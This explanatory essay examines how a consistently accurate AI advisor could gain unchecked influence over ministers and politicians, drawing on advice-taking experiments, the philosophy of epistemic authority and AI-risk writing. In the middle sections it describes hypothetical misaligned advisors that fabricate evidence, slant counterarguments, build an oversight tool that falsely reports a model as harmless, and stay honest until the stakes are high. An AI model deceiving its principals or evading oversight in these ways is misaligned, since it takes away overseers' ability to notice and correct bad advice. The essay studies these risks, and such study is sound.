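# How a consistently reliable AI advisor could accumulate unchecked influence over decision makers

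## How advice, trust and oversight are defined and measured

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends or informs but does not formally decide. A decision maker is the person or body with the formal right to decide. Ministries, hospitals, firms and private individuals consult AI advisors, and as these systems improve, users have reason to disagree with them less often. A long run of good advice gives a decision maker sound reasons to follow the next piece of advice, check it less and put less work into forming an independent opinion. People who study AI risk disagree about whether this process ends in influence that nobody can check. Much of the relevant evidence comes from the psychology of advice taking, an older field with its own standard experiment and measure.

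The health minister of a small country might consult the same AI system every working day, asking questions such as how many doses of flu vaccine to order or whether to close a rural clinic. The system's track record consists of its past recommendations and what the minister knows of how they turned out. By spring, the ministry has counted the leftover vaccine doses and knows how many it should have bought. Learning the right answer after a decision is called ground-truth feedback. If the clinic closes, however, the minister may never find out what would have happened had it stayed open.

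Trust is the minister's willingness to depend on the system, an attitude that an interviewer can ask about. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice, such as ordering the number of doses it recommends. A minister may rely on a system she distrusts because the alternative would take busy officials a week, or trust it but order fewer doses because money is short. Overreliance means following advice when one's own judgment, or a check, would have done better. Identifying it requires knowing how good the advice was as well as what the minister did.

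Dependence means being unable to decide acceptably without the advisor. If the ministry has let its forecasters go and nobody left can produce a passable estimate, the minister is dependent, however critically he or she reads the system's output. Switching the system off for a month would reveal this dependence. Oversight is the ability and practice of noticing bad advice, rejecting it and, if necessary, removing the advisor. A ministry with excellent forecasters who never look at the recommendations has the ability without the practice. Automation complacency, the habit of monitoring a reliable machine so little that its failures go unnoticed, can cause this. An auditor could test for it by planting wrong figures among the recommendations and counting how many get through.

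Unchecked influence is influence over decisions that would continue even if the advice turned bad, because nobody would notice or nobody could act on it. The advice may never turn bad, so a system that has given only good advice for ten years can still have unchecked influence. A minister who accepts ninety-nine recommendations in a hundred may not be under such influence, provided he or she would recognize and reject a bad one. Advice can turn bad through error or because the system is a misaligned advisor, meaning one that pursues aims other than those of the people it advises.

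Baines, Dalal and colleagues, in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, distinguish advisory AI, which leaves the decision to a person, from AI that acts unless a human overseer overrides it and from AI that acts alone. Formally, the minister's system only advises. But if the minister approves whatever it recommends, it becomes hard to tell apart in practice from AI that acts unless overridden.

### The judge-advisor experiment

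Psychologists have mostly measured reliance, and their standard method goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). In this method, an advisor gives an opinion and another person, the "judge", makes the final decision. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) reports that research on groups at the time dealt mainly with members of equal standing, while research on individuals left out interaction. Neither fitted the everyday situation in which one person asks for opinions and then decides alone.

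In a version that Yaniv (2004) describes in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, thirty students answered fifteen questions on a computer about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. They then saw each question again, with their first answer beside that of an anonymous advisor, and typed a final estimate. The computer had drawn the advisor's answer at random from a pool of fifty answers by earlier participants. In Yaniv's sample question, the first estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The students never saw the correct dates, but they received a small bonus for every final estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

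The three numbers yield the measure that most of the field uses:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the minister first thinks of ordering 100,000 doses, the system recommends 160,000, and the minister orders 124,000. The minister has moved 24,000 doses toward the recommendation out of a possible 60,000, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the decision maker ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. When the answer is a choice rather than a number, as in the clinic question, researchers count the share of decisions that match the advice. Treffenstädt notes that this measure is coarse unless people make many decisions, which is one reason numerical questions dominate.

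### How much weight advice deserves

Whether 0.4 is too much or too little depends on how good the advice is. Let s be the typical error of the decision maker's own first estimate and a the typical error of the advice (in statistical terms, their standard deviations). Assume that both estimates are unbiased, so that neither runs too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent of each other. The final estimate is a blend, with weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first estimate, and its expected squared error is

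(1 − w)² s² + w² a²

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − w)s² + 2wa², equals zero. Solving for w gives

w = s² / (s² + a²)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same weight differently. They assume that errors are normally distributed and find the true value that would make the two estimates most likely.

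An advisor exactly as good as oneself should get a weight of 0.5. The weight depends on squared errors, so it rises quickly as the advisor improves. An advisor with a third of one's own error should get 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9.

An equal's advice should count for as much as half of the final estimate because independent errors fall on opposite sides of the truth often enough for averaging to help. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the first estimate in Yaniv's example was 36 years too late and the advice 39 years too early, but their average is off by only a year and a half. Averages are not usually that close. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) point out in *Advice taking when the stakes are high* that the benefit shrinks when both parties err in the same direction. A minister whose first estimate comes from the same reports that the AI system has processed therefore gains less from combining that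 estimate with the system's advice than the formula implies.

The formula also assumes that the decision maker knows s and a, which in practice must be estimated from the track record. Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when people misjudge their ability relative to the advisor's. If the advisor has a third of the minister's error, but the minister overrates his or her own relative ability threefold (measured on the squared errors), the weight on the advice drops from 0.9 to 0.75, and the minister would do slightly better by copying the advice. The assumption of no bias matters most for a misaligned advisor. An advisor that deliberately biases its advice can have a small typical error across a hundred routine questions and still be badly wrong on one that matters to it, and a weight based on the average error doesn't protect against this.

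### Egocentric discounting

People in these experiments usually give advice too little weight relative to their own first opinion, given how accurate each is. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Yaniv's students were about as accurate as their advisors, so a weight near 0.5 would have been appropriate. They gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students were below 0.5. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight was 0.44.

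*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of such experiments. It pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Only what the experimenters had told participants about the advisor had a clear effect of its own. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a poor advisor, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested a good one. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The 0.39 average is, if anything, too high, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and researchers commonly score a move away from the advice as zero rather than negative. Advice from someone who really is more expert than the decision maker deserves more than half the weight, so even 48% is too low for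 such an advisor.

Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that the weights people give to advice often cluster at 0 (they keep their own answer), 0.5 (they average the two answers) and 1 (they adopt the advice completely), so an average of 0.39 does not describe a typical person. How often people adopt the advice completely is more informative about unchecked influence than the mean.

The formula also yields the price of discounting. In the table, the decision maker's own typical error is 100.

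| Advisor's typical error | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.39 | Error when copying the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 45 | 64 | 50 |
| 33 | 0.90 | 32 | 62 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 10 | 61 | 10 |

When the advisor and the decision maker are equally accurate, discounting the advice adds very little error. Yaniv's data are consistent with this. The advice cut the students' average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved the final answers by only a few percent more. With a much better advisor, discounting adds a lot of error, and a person who keeps the weight on advice at 0.39 ends up with six times the error that copying would have produced. The bottom rows also show that once the advisor is several times more accurate, the decision maker's own estimate improves the outcome by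 a few percent at most. This is awkward for anyone who wants decision makers to keep thinking for themselves, because accuracy alone gives them hardly any reason to form an estimate. But a first estimate also gives them something to compare the advice with, and the formula assigns no value to that use.

Researchers disagree about why people discount advice. Yaniv argues that people can recall the reasons for their own answer but have no access to the advisor's. This fits his finding that students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for those who knew less), presumably because they had more reasons to recall. If he is right, advice should be discounted less when the advisor explains its reasoning, which a language model will do on request. Other researchers think that people overrate their own judgment. Others point to anchoring, in which people adjust too little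 from the first number. Treffenstädt thought that the evidence had gone against anchoring, but *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) still lists it among many possible explanations. Others on the list include failing to see that averaging cancels errors, reluctance to use unsolicited advice, anticipated regret at having dropped a right answer, and fear of looking incompetent.

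*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* disputes that discounting advice is a mistake. Participants would earn more if they took more advice, but they bring to the laboratory habits from a world in which trusting too readily can end very badly. On that reading, discounting works as a crude form of oversight that protects people against advisors who are careless or have aims of their own. It makes everyday decisions somewhat less accurate but limits the harm on the rare occasions when the advice is bad.

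### What the experiments leave out

The minister's situation differs from the student's in nearly every respect that matters for long-run influence. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of advice published between 2006 and 2020, and 81.8% of them used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the advisor is an anonymous peer, the two people share no past and expect no future, and the interaction ends within minutes. Treffenstädt observes that in many studies the "advisor" is just a series of computer-generated numbers or answers left over from an earlier experiment, so it cannot react to the judge or try to win the judge over. This is a serious gap for research on misaligned advisors, which are dangerous partly because they can adapt.

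The numerical format also matters, because Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of discounting when people choose between options, as ministers often do. The procedure also requires participants to record an opinion before they see the advice. In several of the experiments they review, people who had not first made their own estimate ended up closer to the advisor's. Someone who consults an AI system before thinking about the question likewise has no estimate of their own.

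Discounting can disappear outside the usual setting. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television game show in which contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day, with up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) at stake. Contestants could ask for advice three times per game, and across 147 advised judgments they gave it an average weight of 0.58. This need not be overreliance, because one of the three sources was the average answer of viewers in the contestant's home town, probably hundreds of people or more, and the average of such a large group can deserve a weight far above one half. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite an experiment in which general practitioners estimated the probability of cancer from written cases and then saw the output of a validated risk algorithm. The doctors gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.54. The cases were hypothetical, but professionals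 were taking advice from a machine, so the experiment is closer to the minister's situation than the student experiments with questions about the Suez Canal.

Weight of advice measures only reliance. A weight of 0.9 may come from a decision maker who has checked the advice and found it excellent or from one who has stopped checking. An experimenter has to include some bad advice to tell the two apart, as Yaniv did in a further study with 76 participants. The computer shifted each person's first estimate by a fixed number of years, half the time towards the truth and half the time away from it. People gave the misleading advice only slightly less weight. Among the more knowledgeable half, advice about 40 years away from their own answer received a weight of 0.33 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.23 when it pointed away. The less knowledgeable half gave the most distant advice slightly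 more weight when it was misleading (0.34) than when it was helpful (0.29). They couldn't tell the difference because they had no feedback and no knowledge of their own to draw on.

In most of these experiments, the advisor also has no track record for the judge to consult. The experimenter describes the advisor in a phrase or not at all. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) was early in tracking advisors' reputations, and found them easier to lose than to gain. Researchers have only more recently given people the same AI advisor over many rounds. An average weight of 0.39 therefore describes how people treat a stranger's opinion on first hearing it, whereas the minister has heard from the same system every working day for years.

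## The view that a good record leads to unchecked influence

On the pessimistic view, an advisor that is right hundreds of times over years of daily use can gain unchecked influence even over sensible people. Several writers have contributed parts of this argument, which in its strongest form has five steps. The health ministry example can illustrate them.

1. The ministry adopts the AI system because it helps. Its vaccine forecasts beat those of the ministry's own staff and take minutes to prepare instead of a week.
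2. Each success raises the weight that the minister gives to the next recommendation. When she overrules the system and turns out to be wrong, the lesson is stronger still.
3. Checks stop seeming worth their cost. Officials who spend three days reworking a forecast and find nothing wrong, month after month, have little to show for it, and the ministry moves them to other work.
4. The ministry's own judgment and its rival sources fall away. Forecasters who no longer forecast lose practice, nobody replaces those who leave, and the consultants who used to give a second opinion now put the question to the same AI system.
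5. A false or self-serving recommendation arrives. It looks like the hundreds of good ones before it, nobody has an independent estimate to set against it, and the minister accepts it.

By the end of the fourth step the system's influence is already unchecked, even if the fifth never comes.

Each step the ministry takes is reasonable, but the steps reinforce each other because the best weight on advice depends on the decision maker's own error as well as the advisor's. If the ministry's forecasters are exactly as accurate as the system, its advice should get a weight of 0.5. If their typical error then doubles for lack of practice, the best weight rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, although the system has not improved. For any single decision, the ministry is right to respond to its loss of skill by relying more on the system, but this gives its forecasters even fewer chances to practise.

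Losing rival sources also makes agreement between reports weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose that each of six sources would repeat a certain false claim one time in ten. All six will be wrong together once in a million times if they are independent, but one time in ten if they all took the claim from the same AI system. A minister with six matching reports can't tell which situation she is in unless she finds out where each report came from.

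Writers who hold this view disagree about where the danger comes from. Some worry that the advisor might have its own aims or that someone might have tampered with it. Others think dependence would grow even if the advisor were entirely honest, because decision makers who stop to check its advice fall behind those who don't.

### An advisor with aims of its own

In January 2026, Rushing posted *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI. The post imagines a busy politician whose misaligned AI advisor wants to turn her against a longtime aide.

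The AI tells the politician, in its usual helpful tone, that the aide is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, other evidence seems to support this. Her chief of staff remarks that the aide has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think tank report, with convincing graphs, criticizes the aide's record on foreign policy. Emails from constituents demand action on the very issue the aide told her to ignore. But the AI fabricated the report, and some of the emails are fake too. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments available.

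She is inclined to believe all this because she once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. Her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. She concluded that she should listen when it disagrees with her. When she has to decide about the aide, she may remember times when the AI was wrong and end up very uncertain, but people turn to their most capable advisor when a decision is hard. Rushing thinks most cases would be less dramatic. The politician would have no particular reason to doubt this claim more than all the other surprising things the AI had told her that turned out to be true.

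Rushing's main claim is that incentives, more than rhetoric, would lead a politician to trust an AI advisor, because trusting it will usually be in her interest. The essay goes through the things that shape people's beliefs and considers whether each would favor the AI. The first is a source's past usefulness, which favors an advisor with a good record. The beliefs of colleagues and authorities also favor the AI, since they consult AI too, and so does repetition. The AI can present a request as good for the politician's voters and her re-election, and can offer the kind of evidence that has convinced her before. It may not need to lie, because it can stress some true facts and leave out others. The hardest thing for it to exploit is a determined habit of checking, which Rushing expects most officials to lack.

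Some items on this list are ordinary persuasion. Any skilled lobbyist can repeat a claim or make it sound good for re-election, even without a record of good advice. A good record gives the politician a reason not to be suspicious, because she has done well by believing the AI and would give up much of its benefit if she treated each statement as a possible lie.

Rushing claims that AI could bring most people to believe something slightly outside respectable opinion, such as that a trusted aide is disloyal, but not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The essay deliberately assumes a worst case in which the AI is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, either because a hostile state corrupted its training or because it seeks power, while different AI systems collude and nobody has taken precautions. The story shows how such an advisor might succeed but leaves open how likely anyone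 is to face one.

Rushing doubts that the truth would come out, partly because the AI decides what the politician sees and can leave a correction out or summarize it unfairly. A correction that did reach her would still be one argument against many, and tobacco executives maintained for a long time that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. A competing AI might expose the lie, but only if it were inclined and able to. Even then, the politician might dismiss the disagreement as the sort of mistake AIs make. People also have to be vigilant about every decision, while the AI has to succeed only on the few it chooses.

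Governments are adopting AI. Rushing cites US defense secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. A reader of the essay added the case of an English police force that banned Israeli football fans from a match, partly because AI had falsely reported a previous visit by their team. The officers evidently didn't check the report, but the error came to light and the police chief resigned, so the AI's influence over that decision was not unchecked in the sense used here.

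*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes the same sequence on a much larger scale. In one of its two endings, the company OpenBrain builds Agent-5, an AI system whose real goal is to make the world safe for its misaligned predecessor, Agent-4. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access in December 2027, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Within a few months it is a trusted advisor to most senior officials, and those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. The officials who rely on it would find losing it as disabling as working without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend.

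Agent-5 then begins to trade favors between politicians and, in its advice, to play down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. A few people notice, but their evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers earlier warnings about AI that did not come true. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

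The scenario also extends the argument from advice to the tools for checking it. Agent-5 builds an instrument that is supposed to reveal what an AI model is thinking. The instrument gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. An overseer who trusts the instrument because it has passed every test makes the same mistake as the officials who trust Agent-5 because its advice has worked. *AI 2027* is fiction, so it can show only that the steps are consistent with one another, and it gives Agent-5 abilities far beyond those of any human advisor.

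### The comparison with human advisors

A commenter under Rushing's essay objected that governments already have misaligned advisors. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats their own fields study or let political biases into their advice. They have considerable influence, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expected AI advisors to cause problems of roughly the same size, unless events became so strange that decision makers had to defer to AI on a massive scale. That could happen if decision makers could no longer understand the issues, even with advisors arguing against each other, and the simple default choices had become catastrophic. The commenter also suspected that developers would not let AI systems say whatever they wanted on the biggest questions, and asked what disastrous belief an AI could spread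 that human advisors could not.

Rushing replied that human advisors had worked under limits that AI may not share. A human advisor finds it difficult to influence many other decision makers, while an AI system can reach far more of them. Much of what decision makers learn will also come through AI, because it will summarize their documents and conversations. Politicians with human advisors still did nearly all of the important thinking themselves, such as judging whether a claim was true, asking what the advisor stood to gain, and talking to people who disagreed. Rushing expected strong AI to support or automate much of that work. He pointed to decisions that each do limited harm but add up to great harm, and did not name any single disastrous belief. One such decision would be dismissing a human advisor who would have objected to later ones.

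The record of human experts is reassuring only if the conditions that produced it still hold with AI advisors. Of the differences Rushing lists, the one about who does the thinking matters most, because it corresponds to the fourth step of the argument. Biased advice does limited damage to a minister who can work through the question herself or ask a rival expert who has done so. The exchange contains no data on whether decision makers will hand over that thinking.

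The commenter had been picturing AI systems weaker than Agent-5, and accepted that the temptation to defer would probably be great with the more capable ones Rushing had in mind. But the commenter thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence". The word matters because a developer looking for persuasion might test how well its AI argues for false claims, find nothing alarming, and still release a system whose every recommendation officials follow. People can be just as tempted to defer to an honest advisor as to one with hidden aims.

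### An honest advisor and the pressure to keep up

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain slows down, shuts off Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-3, an advisor the scenario treats as trustworthy. OpenBrain's chief executive runs most decisions past it, and the President asks for its advice on geopolitics. Its copies keep full reports ready on the hundred questions they think a user is most likely to ask. In one important case, Safer-3 sets out three strategies toward China, and the President still chooses among them himself after consulting his advisors and an oversight committee. But an observer who knew only how much leaders used their AI could not tell whether that AI was Safer-3 or Agent-5.

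Competition is the main reason to expect heavy dependence on AI advisors even when they are honest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments without any AI system plotting against them. Institutions serve people partly because voters and consumers steer them, and partly because institutions need human workers to run. Officials can question or refuse an order, and a government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive. Once AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asked.

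Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes institutions to hand decisions over to AI. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about matters such as investment and supply chains, so a company with strict human oversight would fall behind one that cedes control, and perhaps become unable to compete. States face similar pressure from other states in defense and economic policy, and AI administrators may cost less than human ones in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues expect that institutions that resist will eventually be displaced by others that hand over control. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so human expertise can start to shrink before AI is good enough to replace it.

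Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which politicians still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The results might look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Anyone who wanted to review the AI's reasoning might find it too complex to follow without help from more AI, so the government could receive good advice for years and have no way of telling when the advice got worse. Citizens would still vote, but neither they nor the politicians would control the important decisions any longer.

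How strongly competition pushes firms to skip checks on an AI's advice depends on when mistakes cause losses and who bears them. Imagine two insurers that use the same AI system to set prices. One reviews every price. The other reviews none and gains customers every month because it is quicker and cheaper. If a bad recommendation soon bankrupts the second insurer, competition has rewarded the careful one. If the failure comes ten years later, or taxpayers cover the loss, the careful insurer may go out of business first.

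A health minister faces less competition than an insurer because no rival ministry can take over her patients, but her finance minister still wants savings and the opposition will blame her for delays. Rushing makes the same point about politicians, arguing that those who distrust their AI work more slowly and lose ground to colleagues who trust it. Rivals can avoid this pressure if a law requires all of them to check the AI's advice, as aviation rules require checks on aircraft maintenance. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would hold, because companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion.

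Their case rests more on reasoning and historical parallels than on measurement. One parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens because it hardly needs their taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies the assumption, shared by this account and similar ones, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, legislators and auditors would have time to catch up, and rivals would gain less from each new round of delegation. But a stall would not remove the whole problem, because people can lose practice even while using an advisor that has stopped improving.

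Competition might lead people to give up checks they would rather keep. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that checking also wears down the people who do it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task and ask the user to approve some of them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's plan from material that arrives faster than anyone can read it. After enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also lose skills they no longer practice because the agent does the work, and beginners may never acquire those skills. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most.

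People who hold this view also describe a feedback loop in the AI's training. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge them partly by how often users disapprove. A tired overseer will accept a doubtful plan that reads well, even if an alert one would not. If developers count every approval as a success, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer less attentive. This can happen without any developer intending it and without the system having ambitions of its own. The advisor would still become skilled at winning approval for weak recommendations, which is much of what makes a misaligned advisor dangerous.

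Mitchell and colleagues call the loop a potential one, and their position paper includes no experiment showing that it happens. They answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authority to act, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a document. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The contrast with search engines applies less when an AI system only advises, because a written recommendation is a document that the minister can read at her own pace. It still applies if she receives hundreds of recommendations and her approval puts each one into effect.

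### Four claims behind the argument

The five steps lead to unchecked influence only if a good record raises reliance, so that people who have seen an advisor succeed follow its next recommendation more readily. People's own judgment must also weaken as they use the advisor, or never form in the first place. Rare failures must go unnoticed, which depends partly on how much effort a check takes and how often it finds a problem. The case of the misaligned advisor also depends on the claim that a past record does not reveal motives. Game theorists have modeled a patient deceiver that gives honest advice until the stakes are high enough, and up to that moment its record would match that of an advisor with no hidden aims. An honest advisor could gain unchecked influence even if this last claim were false.

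## The view that earned influence is deserved and can be withdrawn

A minister who follows an AI system that has been right for years may be doing her job well. On the optimistic view, the system has earned its influence, and she is more likely to trust it too little than too much. She can also withdraw that influence. If the system's forecasts of vaccine demand go wrong, she will see clinics run out, trust it less and ask someone else. Hardly anyone disputes that good advice is worth following, so the optimistic view depends mostly on the claim that trust falls when advice gets worse.

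### What people lose by ignoring good advice

Statistical formulas have beaten expert judgment in most comparisons since the 1950s. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which formulas predicted human health and behavior 10% better than people did on average. Still, many of the 240 firms in a 2003 survey cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) used no algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, but the survey can't show that the algorithms were the reason, because well-run firms may have been the first to adopt them.

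Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 people to find out why forecasters reject a better method. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They saw eight facts about a real student, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted how the student had done compared with classmates. One group practiced on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. Another group watched a statistical model make the 15 predictions, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus for ten more students on their own forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

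Every group would have earned more by choosing the model, which would have paid participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. The same happened in a later task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, where the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Across the experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. Even the 610 who saw the model do better tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. People lost much less confidence in a human forecaster after seeing that person make larger mistakes. Expectations may be part of the reason, since people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked only 6 correctly.

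*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's than to identical advice labeled as other people's, contrary to the general dislike of machines that the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Logg and colleagues told half of them that the estimate came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. People gave the estimate a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar for predicting the chart position of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and for predicting whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against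 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone how the forecasters had performed, 66% of participants chose the model over their own estimate, and 88% chose it over another participant's. In the original experiments, too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem willing to trust a formula until they see it make mistakes. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Qin and colleagues, pooled 163 studies and found that people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than a person and did not think the task required attention to individual circumstances.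 A vaccine forecast meets those conditions better than a decision about closing a village's only clinic.

Even people who prefer algorithms give them too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 participants, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's guesses, so participants should have given it a weight close to 1. They gave it 0.34. They gave 0.24 to advice from one randomly chosen person, which should have received about 0.5, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on questions such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals largely ignored advice from any source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That comparison rests on only three forecasts,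 and on one of them the advice was badly wrong.

Forming an opinion first can make people worse at using advice. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some participants could form an opinion first, while others knew too little about the food to do so. The second group was more accurate because they weighed the estimates evenly instead of favoring their own. Requiring decision makers to write down an estimate before they see the advice may preserve their independence, but it can also make them less accurate on ordinary questions.

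These experiments make a good case that people underuse accurate advice, but they don't show that people give advice weight because the advisor has earned it. In the photograph experiment, attributing an identical number to an "algorithm" raised the weight people gave it by half, before they had seen the algorithm succeed at anything. The label helped them because the number happened to be excellent, but it would have added just as much weight to a bad number.

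### When a better advisor becomes an authority

Some philosophers go further and argue that a sufficiently good advisor should replace one's own reasoning. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which asks when anyone has the right to direct another person's actions. Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. The health minister already has reason to prevent flu deaths without wasting money. If she does this better by ordering what the system recommends, the system meets Raz's condition. Raz also held that the authority's direction should replace her own reasons. For example, two people who bring a dispute to an arbitrator give him their reasons to weigh, and weighing them again after his decision would defeat the purpose.

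In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief. If a person judges conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by figuring it out herself, the authority's belief should replace her other reasons for an opinion on the matter, not just be added to them.

A simple calculation supports Zagzebski. Suppose the AI system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the minister alone is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. In a hundred questions they will disagree on 32 on average, and the system will be right on 28.5 of these and the minister on 3.5. The minister gets 95 questions right if she always defers, but only 82.5 if she overrules the system in half of the disagreements without being able to tell which ones it got wrong.

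Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has given up her own reasons has no way to notice when the authority has gone wrong. If it says something absurd or monstrous, she has already set aside the beliefs that would have let her recognize this. Lackey is especially concerned about experts who exploit people's deference to harm them. She would treat experts as advisors, whose word is evidence to consider along with everything else one knows, even when that evidence is very strong.

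By the same arithmetic, the system makes five errors in a hundred questions, and the minister would have answered 3.5 of those correctly. If she no longer forms opinions, she can't notice any of these 3.5 errors. If she does form them, and investigates each disagreement instead of overruling the system, she could in principle get 98.5 questions right. Her opinion is valuable for showing her which answers to check, even though it adds almost nothing as a vote. However, she would have to investigate 32 questions and would find that the system had been right on 28.5 of them, so a busy ministry will be tempted to stop investigating.

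Defenders of Zagzebski's position can reply that the authority's belief replaces only the minister's reasons about the question itself. She keeps her reasons for thinking the authority reliable, so she can still withdraw her trust if, for example, she learns that someone has tampered with the system. Raz also left room for some errors to cancel an authority's claim, and he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the error may be tiny but anyone can see it. A total that is off by thousands may go unnoticed until somebody repeats the sum. A recommendation to buy more vaccine than the country has people would be a clear mistake, but a forecast that is 20% too low or a slightly slanted account of which clinics to close would not.

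Philosophers have begun to ask whether an AI system can be an authority of this kind. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accuracy is not enough, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. Raz's test requires only that people do better by following the authority, so someone who accepts it could regard even a completely opaque system as an authority if its record is good enough.

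Raz himself made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people would not want even an expert with excellent judgment to choose their friends. How many of a government's decisions fall under this exception is a political question, and in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued about it in public.

### The dispute of November 2026

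On November 25, the news site Axios reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Supporters of this idea argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. They reason that if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. This argument applies something close to Raz's test to society as a whole.

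The report linked the idea to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. It also quoted him as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

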